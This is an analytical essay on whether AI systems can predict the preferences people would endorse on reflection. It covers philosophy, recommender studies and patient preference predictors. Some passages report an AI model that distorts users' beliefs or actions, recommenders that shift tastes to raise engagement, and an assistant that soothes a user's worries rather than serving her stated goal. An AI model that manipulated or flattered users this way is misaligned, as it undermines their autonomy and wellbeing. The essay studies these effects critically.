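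Railton appeals to psychology. When people wonder whether something they want is really good for them, they usually suspect that they know too little or have been swayed by one striking feature. If they became convinced that they would not want it on full reflection, most would count that against acting on the desire, even if the desire remained. Norlin's smaller change to the theory is to ask what a person would want if they knew all that *they* were capable of knowing, so that the adviser has no abilities the person lacks. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati's separate objection that the theory ties people to their current motives even when they would like to become someone else. He counts a person's ideals among their motives, so the adviser has to take them into account.

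*An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) continues the dispute with the case of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival nearby. Music would be good for David in itself, whereas Lonnie's fluids are a means to health. If the adviser, an idealised David, recommends the festival because David already loves music, the recommendation depends on David's present desires. That is a problem for Railton, who wants facts about a person's good to be independent of their opinions. If David has no feeling for music and would acquire one only with the adviser's knowledge, it is unclear why the actual David should go. And if only the idealised David could tell that the festival would be good for him, Zhuang argues, the theory implies that what is good for David is what he thinks is good for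 him.

Zhuang is too quick to dismiss the middle case, because people do come to love things they had no feeling for, and are often glad that somebody dragged them along. But "you would love this if you knew more" is a different claim from "you love this and didn't know it was on". The second can be based on something David already accepts. Norlin calls it an empirical question whether people would care what their better-informed selves wanted for them. We can at least test that part by giving people the information and seeing whether they accept the advice.

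### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can check a forecast of a person's choice against what the person eventually chooses. To check a claim about an endorsed wish, they would have to get the person to reflect, and different ways of reflecting may produce different answers.

Railton discusses this problem in two footnotes. In one, he says that giving people the information and abilities they need may disturb their psychology and so change what we are trying to measure. Merely thinking about one's preferences tends to affect them. In the other, he defends the idea that there is a definite fact about what A+ would want. It is fairly clear how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned one fact about milk, and a person could reach full knowledge through a long series of such steps. But this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is "a big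 'if'".

Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to give up meat. She could watch a film about a slaughterhouse and then talk to a friend who became ill on a vegan diet, or she could talk to the friend first. If she sees the film first, she might hear her friend's story as a practical problem with a solution. If she hears the story first, she might find the film manipulative. She would have the same information either way, but she could end up with different wishes, each of which she would sincerely stand by.

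*Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that this is a general problem. People favour a medical treatment when they read its survival rate and turn against it when they read its death rate, though the two numbers carry the same information. Their preferences also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate each one or put a price on it. The paper concludes that asking people what they want partly creates the answer.

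Philosophers disagree about why desires should be idealised at all. David Enoch compares reflection to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch reads. If it did, charging the battery couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, careful reflection makes sense if it helps a person discover what is good for them, but if their desires determine what is good for them, Enoch sees no reason to prefer the reflective ones. Sobel answers with a careful test of someone's favourite ice cream. The tester cleans the person's palate between flavours, varies the order and makes sure the person is equally hungry each time. These steps don't presuppose a right answer. They give the person an accurate idea of what each flavour is like, and the person's preference then determines which is their favourite.

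Sobel's answer gives a developer a usable rule: a fair process of reflection should change people only by improving their understanding of the options. But varying the order of the flavours identifies a favourite only if the person prefers the same one whatever the order.

### Present and later selves

Sobel also objected in 1994 that a person's outlook changes over the years, so a better-informed Ruth at thirty and a better-informed Ruth at sixty may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them would be arbitrary, and combining their advice requires some way of weighing it.

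*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers a remedy for this, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The essay is about Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought better. An AI could simulate many versions of a person, developed from different starting points and along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade as a parliament. This would produce a single answer, but the essay acknowledges that the answer depends on which versions get a seat, and that a random selection would produce "a vote by the mad" if most of the possible paths led to insanity.

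Preferences can change within weeks. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) had 160 people rate 52 everyday preferences in seven surveys over thirteen weeks. At each survey, participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. The researchers had complete ratings for 470 of these events that went ahead. After 17.5% of them, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this may be ordinary wavering, since people's ratings vary over two weeks even when nothing has happened.

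The team then tested whether language models keep up with such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 invented users, who mentioned life events without saying how their preferences had changed. One woman who used to enjoy Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the reply that suited the user's current preference 52.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. That model is no longer among the strongest, and Li and colleagues made the test hard on purpose by keeping only questions that five models got wrong without the conversations. When a preference had changed, all 25 models chose the outdated one more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest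 models by 11 to 22 points.

Knowing which preference is current still doesn't settle which one the person would stand by. The new chief executive might regard her taste for direct advice as progress, or as something the job has done to her. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a case with no stable answer, in which someone considering marriage knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they stay single. A predictor could be right about both later preferences and still not know what to advise.

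### When the missing value can't be predicted

The difficulties so far concern how to find out what someone would stand by, but in some choices there may be nothing yet to find out. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues this even for an ideal AI that draws the right conclusion from any data that exist. In an easy choice, where a person could in principle rank the options alone, such an AI makes deciding faster and more accurate. Villiger argues that in two other kinds of choice, it cannot tell people which option is rational.

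One kind involves options that the philosopher Ruth Chang calls *on a par*. Someone deciding whether to become a doctor or a philosopher might find that neither is better, yet a coin toss would be the wrong way to choose because helping people and pursuing truth are such different goods. Chang suggests that people can then commit to an option. A student might decide to be the kind of person who takes responsibility for others, and this creates a new reason to choose medicine.

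Such cases are hard to detect from behaviour. A person who commits to tennis over football will go on choosing tennis, just like someone who always preferred it, and a person who drifts into tennis without committing may choose football next time, just like someone who doesn't care. So a predictor may report that the student has wanted to be a doctor all along, when it was still up to the student to decide. The prediction could even come true, because a student who committed to medicine might stand by it for life, but the student could have done the same with philosophy. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag possible cases of parity, for instance when the values at stake differ in kind, neither outweighs the other and several explanations fit the data equally well.

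The other kind is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a *transformative* choice, and the standard example is becoming a parent. Paul argues that people can't know what parenthood is like for them until they become parents, and that becoming one may change what they value. An AI could ask other parents how much they valued it, but Villiger points out that their numbers mean nothing without a way to convert their scale to that of the person choosing. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and nobody has found such points for how much people value things. Ratings from 1 to 7 are easier to collect, but people may mean different things by a 5.

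A predictor might use the person's own data instead, such as how many videos of babies they watch. But the videos suggest something about parenthood only when combined with a general rule, such as that people who watch many of them tend to enjoy being parents, and that rule is based on other people. A rule could also come from the person's own past, such as that the things they write about most warmly usually turn out well for them, but that rule isn't about parenthood. Villiger concludes that the prediction rests either on other people's experience of the thing in question or on the person's experience of something else.

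This seems too strict as an objection to using the prediction. A doctor's estimate of how long a patient will take to recover is also based on other patients, and the patient would be foolish to ignore it. Villiger considers the reply that only accuracy matters, and grants for the sake of argument that the predictions are accurate. The person would then know that they enjoy going out now and would prefer staying at home with a child later. They would still have to decide how much weight to give each preference, and Villiger holds that prediction cannot answer that question because it is about what one ought to do.

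An AI might also simulate the person as a parent and let the person talk to the simulation. Villiger doubts that this would help more than talking to a real parent who used to be similar to the person, because the simulation has never looked after a child.

### Four stand-ins

Most decisions are neither transformative nor between options that are on a par, and for these a developer can at least look for evidence of what people would stand by. There are four kinds of evidence, and Ruth's pantry shows that none is always right. On reflection, Ruth would stand by small bags of crisps, soup on weekdays and a cereal with less sugar.

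| | Crisps | Weekday dinners | Cereal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideals she states | Small bags | Cooking from scratch | The usual brand |
| What she regrets later | The large bag | The vegetables she threw away | Nothing, as she hasn't read the label |
| Limits she sets herself | Buys only small bags | None | None |
| What she chooses after a week's thought with the facts | Small bags | Soup, if she is honest about her evenings | A brand with less sugar |

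**Stated ideals** are what people say they would like to want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built recommendation systems that targeted either what people would choose (their actual preferences) or what they would like to choose (their ideal preferences). In a preregistered experiment with 6,488 people, recommendations based on ideal preferences got somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off and were more likely to think their time was well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and more likely to say they would use it again.

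This is good evidence that ideals contain something useful that choices leave out. But participants reported both their ideals and most of the benefits themselves, so the experiment can't distinguish people who are better off from people who are just pleased with recommendations meant to improve them. An ideal can also be somebody else's. A system that served Ruth's ideals would fill her fridge with fresh vegetables, which she would enjoy getting more than cooking.

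**Later regret** has the advantage that the person has seen how things turned out. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose that an app should recommend an outing only if it expects little regret, which they define for person i and activity k as

Rᵢₖ = maxⱼ Uᵢⱼ − Uᵢₖ,

where U is the enjoyment of an activity minus the cost of getting there. If dinner across town is worth 3 to someone and the café next door is worth 5, the regret is 2, although the dinner was worth having. To calculate this, someone has to know how the evening at the café would have gone. Uğurel and Yabe say that nobody can observe this in real life, and so they tested their rule on simulated travellers.

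The regret people feel is a different quantity. The diner who never thought of the café feels none. Another diner may regret a sensible choice of restaurant because the chef was ill that night.

A January 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows how approval in the moment can differ from later judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated classifiers on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude to find those that might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions, by the users' own standards. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000.

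Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than to conversations in general. The approval rate fell below average when there were signs that users had adopted a distorted judgment or acted on it, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

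So regret reveals some mistakes, but not those that people are still making, like Ruth's mistake about the cereal. The study also compared different groups of conversations, labelled by software, rather than following the same people from approval to regret. People who return to complain may be unusual.

Limits that people set on themselves are harder to fake than ideals because people have to give something up to keep them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Those given software for setting daily time limits on their own apps spent about 22 minutes a day (16%) less on social media, web browsers and YouTube over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to set limits. Using an economic model fitted to the results, the researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

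That estimate assumes that the person who sets the limit is the one whose wishes count, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume about the considered self. This is reasonable for people who chose their limits freely and kept them, but people can also set limits out of shame or because a partner complains. They also set limits only on temptations they have noticed. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems, so those who most need a limit may set one that is too generous, or none.

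**Repeated choices after deliberation** come closest to the definition of an endorsed wish, because the person gets the facts, some time, and another chance to choose. If somebody changes their mind after learning about the sugar, the new choice is better evidence than the old one. Making the same choice again is weaker evidence than it looks, because the person may be sticking to their earlier decision. *Constructive Alignment* reports that people often come to value an option more after choosing it and a rejected one less, mainly when their preferences were weak to begin with. Deliberation also favours options that are easy to defend in words, so Ruth may talk herself into cooking from scratch a second time.

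The stand-ins fail in different ways, so they are more useful together. If Ruth's ideals, regrets, limits and considered choices all point to small bags, there is little doubt that she would stand by wanting them. If they disagree, a careful assistant has a good reason to ask her.

### A test a developer could run

Suppose a company wants to know whether its grocery assistant can predict customers' endorsed wishes as well as their habits. It could recruit 900 customers and pick one decision for each, such as whether to buy large or small bags of crisps. It should leave out decisions like buying milk, where the assistant predicts that people will do what they would endorse, because a system that predicts only choices would get those right too.

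1. Before anything else happens, the assistant records what it expects each customer to choose and what it expects them to stand by. Nobody shows the customers these predictions.
2. Every customer chooses as usual.
3. The company divides the customers at random into three groups of 300. Two groups get the same facts about both options and a week to think, but one group reads the case for small bags first and the other reads the case for large bags first. The third group gets the week without the facts.
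4. All the customers choose again, and the choice applies to their real orders for a month.
5. At the end of the month, each customer sees both of their choices and says which option they stand by.

The company would score the assistant's second prediction against the answers that the two groups with the facts gave in the last step. It would compare that score with those of three simple alternatives: the customer's original questionnaire, the assistant's forecast of the customer's choice, and the answer that most customers gave. If the assistant can't beat the last of these, it has learned something about customers in general but nothing about Ruth. The third group shows how often people change their minds without new information.

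Comparing the two reading orders shows how much customers' answers depend on which case they read first. Suppose that 60% of those who read the case for small bags first end up standing by small bags, compared with 45% of those who read it second. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If order changed no one's answer, the two percentages would be about equal, so the answer depends on order for at least roughly 15% of customers. An assistant that gives one answer per customer can be right about those people in only one of the two orders, so its accuracy averaged over both can be at most 100 − 15/2, or 92.5%. Equal percentages would not prove that order has no effect, because some people might move towards whichever case they read first while others moved away from it.

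The company would still have chosen which facts to include and decided that a week and a month were long enough. Someone who thinks pleasure gets too little attention in leaflets about food could object to both the facts and the results. Customers who know the company will ask them to explain their choices may also give answers that are easy to defend. A month is too short to catch people who take a year to change their minds. The method also works only for decisions that people can make again, which include buying small bags but not having a child.

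## When the forecast changes the person

A grocery company testing its assistant has to hide the predictions from customers, who might choose differently if they saw them. Products in daily use don't keep forecasts separate from choices. An app forecasts what someone will choose, uses the forecast to decide what to show them, and trains on what they pick. Its next forecast is then partly a prediction of how its own choice of what to show affects them.

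### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose Ruth watches something every evening and likes crime series and gardening programmes equally, so from a shuffled list she would choose crime half the time. After a few evenings, an app happens to forecast 60% crime and lists crime first. Because of that order, she picks crime on 40% of the evenings when she would otherwise have chosen gardening, so she watches crime on 70% of evenings that month. Watching also changes her taste, so each month the share of crime she would pick from a shuffled list moves halfway towards the share she watched. In later months, the app's forecast is the share of crime she watched the month before. The last column gives the forecast's average penalty, the negative log-likelihood.

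| Month | Crime, from a shuffled list | The app's forecast | Crime, when listed first | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 70% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 76% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 68% | 76% | 81% | 0.50 |
| 12 | 96% | 97% | 97% | 0.12 |

The penalty falls by four-fifths over the year because Ruth becomes easier to predict; the app still only copies last month's figure. If the app had started with a forecast of 40% crime, it would have listed gardening first, and by month 12 she would have been watching gardening on 97% of evenings, with the same penalty. Two opposite forecasts could both have come true, so the accuracy of either is little evidence of what she liked at the start. A shuffled list would have shown in month 1 that she had no favourite, but by month 12 it would confirm the forecast.

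Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for forecasts that influence what they predict, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the work on it. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers from a concert down the fastest road that it jams. Some American school districts forecast which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then help them. When the help works, the pupil graduates and the forecast is wrong, so an accuracy score would count the school's success as an error.

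Retraining on newer data does not remove the problem. A model is *stable* when no other settings would better fit the data people produce while it is in use with its current settings. In Ruth's case, "always crime" and "always gardening" are both stable. A developer who retrains until the error stops falling will arrive at one of them and will not be able to tell from the fit that the other was possible.

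A model is *optimal* if no other model has a lower error when each is measured on the data it brings about. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider optimality the better goal in general, and for traffic it surely is. It is more worrying for people's tastes, because a system can lower its error either by matching them or by making the person more predictable.

A recommender may need very little skill to get high ratings by changing people's tastes. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's taste p and an item q as vectors of length 1, and the person's rating of the item as p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each item, the taste becomes p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1, where η sets how strongly items affect the person's taste. Tastes therefore move towards things people like and away from things they dislike. If η is 0.2 and the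 first rating is 0.3, showing the same item five times raises the rating to 0.62, and showing it ten times raises it to 0.89. In this model, a recommender only has to find one thing the person mildly likes and repeat it. The model leaves out boredom, which would lower the ratings of a repeated item.

### Two boxes and an AI

A forecast can affect people who never see it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies with 1,305 participants using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In their version, Box A holds $1. Box B holds $3 if an AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. The participant knows that the contents are already fixed, but not what the AI predicted.

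Taking both boxes always pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone. But someone who believes the AI can predict their choice may reason that if they take only Box B, the AI will have predicted that and filled the box.

In the first two studies, between 41% and 45% of participants took only Box B, giving up a guaranteed dollar, when they believed an AI had predicted their choice. When a random device decided what went into the box, 26% did so in one study and 15% in the other. In the pooled studies, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI as with the random device (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

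Naito and Shirado estimate that participants earned 10.7% to 42.9% less than people who always take both boxes would, depending on what the AI is assumed to have predicted. About 43% of participants gave up a dollar by taking only one box. If the AI always predicts that people will take one box, taking both pays $4, so the average loss is 10.7%. If it always predicts that they will take both, taking both pays only $1, so the average loss is 42.9%. Since about 18% gave up the dollar even with a random device, the loss due to the AI is closer to 6% to 25%.

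Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. They infer this from the choice to take only Box B, which has other explanations. Some participants said they took only Box B because they expected the AI to predict they would be cautious and wanted to do the opposite. If the AI had predicted that, the box would have been empty. People who like taking risks were also more likely to take only Box B.

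Participants' stated beliefs do not quite justify taking only Box B either. On average they thought the AI would be right about 62% of the time, and those who took one box believed this no more firmly than those who took both. Even if someone treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, taking Box B alone pays more on average only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. At 62%, it pays an average of $1.86, while taking both boxes pays $2.14.

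The experiments show little about ordinary advice. No program made predictions, and participants received no forecast or recommendation. The rules also tied their pay to the prediction, unlike when an app suggests a film. The third study used invented situations closer to everyday life, such as a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. People chose the equivalent of one box in 27% of cases when an AI made the prediction, 37% when a human expert did, and 11% when nobody did. The effect is therefore not limited to AI, and it seems most likely to occur where employers, lenders or others reward people for fitting a forecast.

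In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted one box, and for the other half it always predicted both. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% even though its predictions never changed, mainly because people in the second group increasingly took both boxes.

These participants may have learned that Box B was always empty. But in the other group Box B was always full, and similar learning should have led people to take both boxes and collect $4. Instead, they kept giving up the dollar about as often as before. Anyone who took only Box B each time saw a full box and a correct prediction, and never found out that taking both would have paid more.

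*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on personalised advice, comes closer to how people use AI. It reports that participants reconsidered their own rankings more often and moved closer to the AI's, although the AI had offered no new evidence. Their opinion of the AI did not detectably change, so a company that relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed the influence.

### People who train the recommender

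Other people respond to a forecaster by trying to steer it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest nothing new. Separately, they told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end. The player actually chose every song in these sessions at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

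People who thought likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, skipped more songs in the first few seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have spent the session giving feedback instead of enjoying the music.

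Participants may have taken the remark about likes as a request to use the button. The promise of recommendations is better evidence because it didn't mention a button. About 47% of participants also described doing similar things on their own accounts, though the researchers used ChatGPT to sort the answers, so the figure is rough. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed, browsed privately, or left music playing in an empty room to confuse the algorithm. One explained that "what I like today might not be what I will like tomorrow".

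A like given for this reason is closer to a self-report than to a choice, since the person is telling the system something. The message is also meant for one particular system, so if a new recommender gets more likes than the old one, people may prefer its suggestions, or they may be working harder to correct them. Cen and colleagues did not test whether such efforts get people better recommendations.

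Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out mathematically when they would. Shirali takes the two selves from Kleinberg and colleagues' session-length model, in which the deliberate self decides whether to start an item and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Once one of those songs starts, the user keeps listening, and a platform that maximises listening time counts this as a success.

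The user can refuse the singer's songs until the platform stops offering them, but then goes without music for a while. Let r(b) be the value of calm music to the user and r(a) the value of the singer's. When enough other users really do want the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if the user looks ahead by more than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

recommendations. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, this is 5 recommendations. If the singer is worth 9, it is 10. The closer the temptation comes to being as good as the real thing, the more patience the user needs. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept the singer every time, and the platform goes on offering the singer.

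Shirali finds that a small, deliberately tedious signal helps, such as an extra click to show disinterest. Suppose the singer's songs hold the user twice as long as calm music, and the tedium of the click subtracts 0.5 from the value the user gets. In the example with values of 10 and 8, the user then has to look ahead by 3.25 recommendations instead of 5. The click works because it lets the deliberate self communicate without giving up the music. But the model assumes that users know what each kind of music is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategy, so it is useful for identifying what affects the burden, not for estimating how heavy it is in practice.

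### Penalising changes in taste

Users who steer a recommender may be working against its training. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 that systems optimised to predict behaviour may change it in unforeseen ways. The pressure to change behaviour is stronger when a company trains a recommender for engagement over months instead of for the next click. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because there is more content for them or people who have them choose more consistently, so moving users towards those tastes raises engagement.

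*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating how a recommender would change users' tastes before releasing it. Engineers would use past logs to train a model of how users' tastes change, then use that model to simulate users' responses to the new recommender. They would compare the predicted tastes with two reference points, the user's initial tastes and the tastes the user would develop if a recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The new recommender's score would include both how much users engage with the items they choose and how much those items would be worth to someone with each set of reference tastes.

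The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes. Ordinary long-term training moved the users toward such tastes and scored 7.49 for engagement. But the items they ended up choosing were worth −0.08 by their original tastes and −1.09 by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. With the penalty, engagement fell to 5.28, while the other two scores rose to 6.21 and 4.57.

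The method gave up about 30% of engagement to keep users close to where they would otherwise have been. The experiment cannot show that real users would benefit, because the researchers built an environment that rewards manipulation and trained the recommender on the same scores they used to judge it.

The reference points are also open to question. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that people tend to follow recommendations closely even when they are random, so a random feed influences people too. Dean and Morgenstern show how to keep people's tastes where they started by recommending a mixture of items whose pulls cancel out, if the available items are varied enough. But this might prevent a person from coming to love jazz when they otherwise would have.

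### Manipulation or learning

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person a system should serve if it can change them. Their example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one scores +100. Any system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will therefore convert him, as long as it looks at least three steps ahead. The paper compares eight rules for choosing whose judgment counts, and finds a fault in each. Five of them are:

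| Whose judgment counts | The fault |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to turn them into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if it leaves them approving |
| The person at the start | The system may hold them to views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping them improve on that |
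| Every possible version of the person, each compared with having no system | Often only doing nothing passes |

An assistant that serves the preferences a person starts with can still influence that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make him hate that life. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into becoming a poet and keep him at it even after he came to hate it.

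Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also describe a case where the influence seems welcome. Suppose Bob dreads practising the piano, and the first session scores −100. After that he loves it, and each session scores +100. A rule based only on the scores can't allow the piano lessons and rule out the conspiracy theories, so the difference has to lie in how the change came about.

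*Recommended Selves* (2026) draws on an account of online manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's weaknesses and stops them making decisions they can endorse as their own. This account separates Bob's two cases fairly well, since a piano teacher works openly. The account is harder to apply when influence changes what a person would endorse. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is content with that, and would still be content if someone told her how it happened.

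Designers cannot simply forbid influence. *Constructive Alignment* points out that people accept much deliberate shaping, including moral education and campaigns against smoking. It proposes limiting how much and how fast a system may change someone's preferences. Designers could apply such a limit without deciding which changes are good, but it would slow down a good teacher as much as a manipulator.

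Often a better safeguard is to ask the person beforehand about both the process and the result. People who sign up for piano lessons know roughly how they may change and can stop. Alice said in advance what she wanted, and an assistant that takes her instruction seriously would at least remind her of it before ordering a burger. Users of a feed cannot agree to its effects because nobody tells them what those effects are likely to be. The estimates that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 could help here, if companies showed them to users as well as to engineers. Ruth might be happy to hear that in a year she would be watching almost nothing but crime series, or she might ask for the list to be shuffled.

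## Predicting for patients who cannot decide

Unlike Ruth, who can object when an app is wrong about her, a patient in a coma cannot object, and somebody still has to decide on their treatment. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stops at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

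In many countries, the *surrogate* (usually a close relative) who decides for a patient like S is supposed to use *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) divides this into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in these circumstances if they had been able to, and the moral claim is that the surrogate ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the question.

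Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, set out where substituted judgment fits among the usual standards for surrogates. If the patient left instructions, such as an *advance directive* stating which treatments they would accept, the surrogate should follow them. Many patients leave no instructions, or leave vague ones that don't fit the situation. The surrogate should then use substituted judgment, which means working out what the patient would have wanted from their values and past choices. If nobody knows anything about these, the surrogate should choose what is in the patient's best interests, judged by what a reasonable person would want.

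An assistant that guesses which cereal Ruth would stand by could have asked her instead, but nobody can ask S. Because S. can't decide for herself, a prediction doesn't displace a decision of hers, and the only alternative is her relatives' guesses. Some patients have no relative or friend to guess for them. This makes medicine the clearest case for letting a prediction stand in for a person.

### How well relatives guess

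Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise a review of 16 studies that they had published the year before. Each study asked patients what they would want in imaginary medical situations and asked their surrogates, separately, to predict the answers. One study asked patients to imagine that they had spent months in a coma after a stroke, were breathing by machine and were unlikely to wake, and to say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped. Over 151 situations and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates did no better if the patient had chosen them, rather than their being next of kin, or if they had discussed the patient's wishes.

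Newer figures are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies in which people imagined losing their mental abilities, reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. When asked whether their partner would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the partner's heart or breathing stopped, 27.3% gave the wrong answer, and others said they had no idea. More than 80% of respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well.

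Even these percentages can overstate how well relatives know patients' wishes, because patients often want the same thing as each other. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 patients and their surrogates considered treatments for an imaginary stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates guessed correctly for 96% of patients. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who knew nothing about the patients could have scored 97.5% by always guessing yes. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

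A statistic called *kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the stroke example, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951. κ is about 0.18. Over the study's four situations, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, but κ was at most 0.18.

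The gap was even wider in the Swiss survey, where 94.6% of people said they would rather forgo life-prolonging treatment once doctors had judged recovery unlikely, but only 81.3% correctly predicted their partner's answer. A program that predicted the most common answer for everyone could therefore be more accurate than relatives, but it would be wrong about every patient who wanted something else.

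### Predicting from other people, or from the patient

Shalowitz and colleagues tried something close to that. They used polls on which states of health Americans consider no better than death to write a single rule, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and does not want it otherwise. Where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these situations were easier.

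The rule matched the relatives' accuracy without using any information about the individual patient, which weakens the argument that relatives should decide because they know the patient best. The tie doesn't show that relatives know nothing, because they may have been right about different patients than the rule was. If so, a method that used both would be more accurate than either alone.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the *Patient Preference Predictor*. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and wishes in imaginary medical situations, and look for patterns by characteristics such as age, religion and education. For an unconscious patient, the predictor would then estimate how likely someone with the patient's characteristics would be to want a given treatment. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles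 that Rid and Wendler considered. Doctors and relatives could use the estimate as one point for discussion, follow it unless the surrogate objects, or follow it unless there is a compelling reason to think it contradicts the patient's values.

Relatives may prefer the weakest of these. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient who could not, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. But a common theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use a predictor because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

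Critics of Rid and Wendler objected that age and religion are the wrong basis for deciding whether a patient lives. In reply, Earp and colleagues proposed a *Personalized Patient Preference Predictor*, or P4, in 2024. It is a kind of digital twin, made by *fine-tuning* a language model, which means training it further, on text that comes from or describes the patient. This text could include medical records, emails, blog posts, questionnaire answers and purchases. Engineers could give medical records more influence than purchases by repeating them more often during training.

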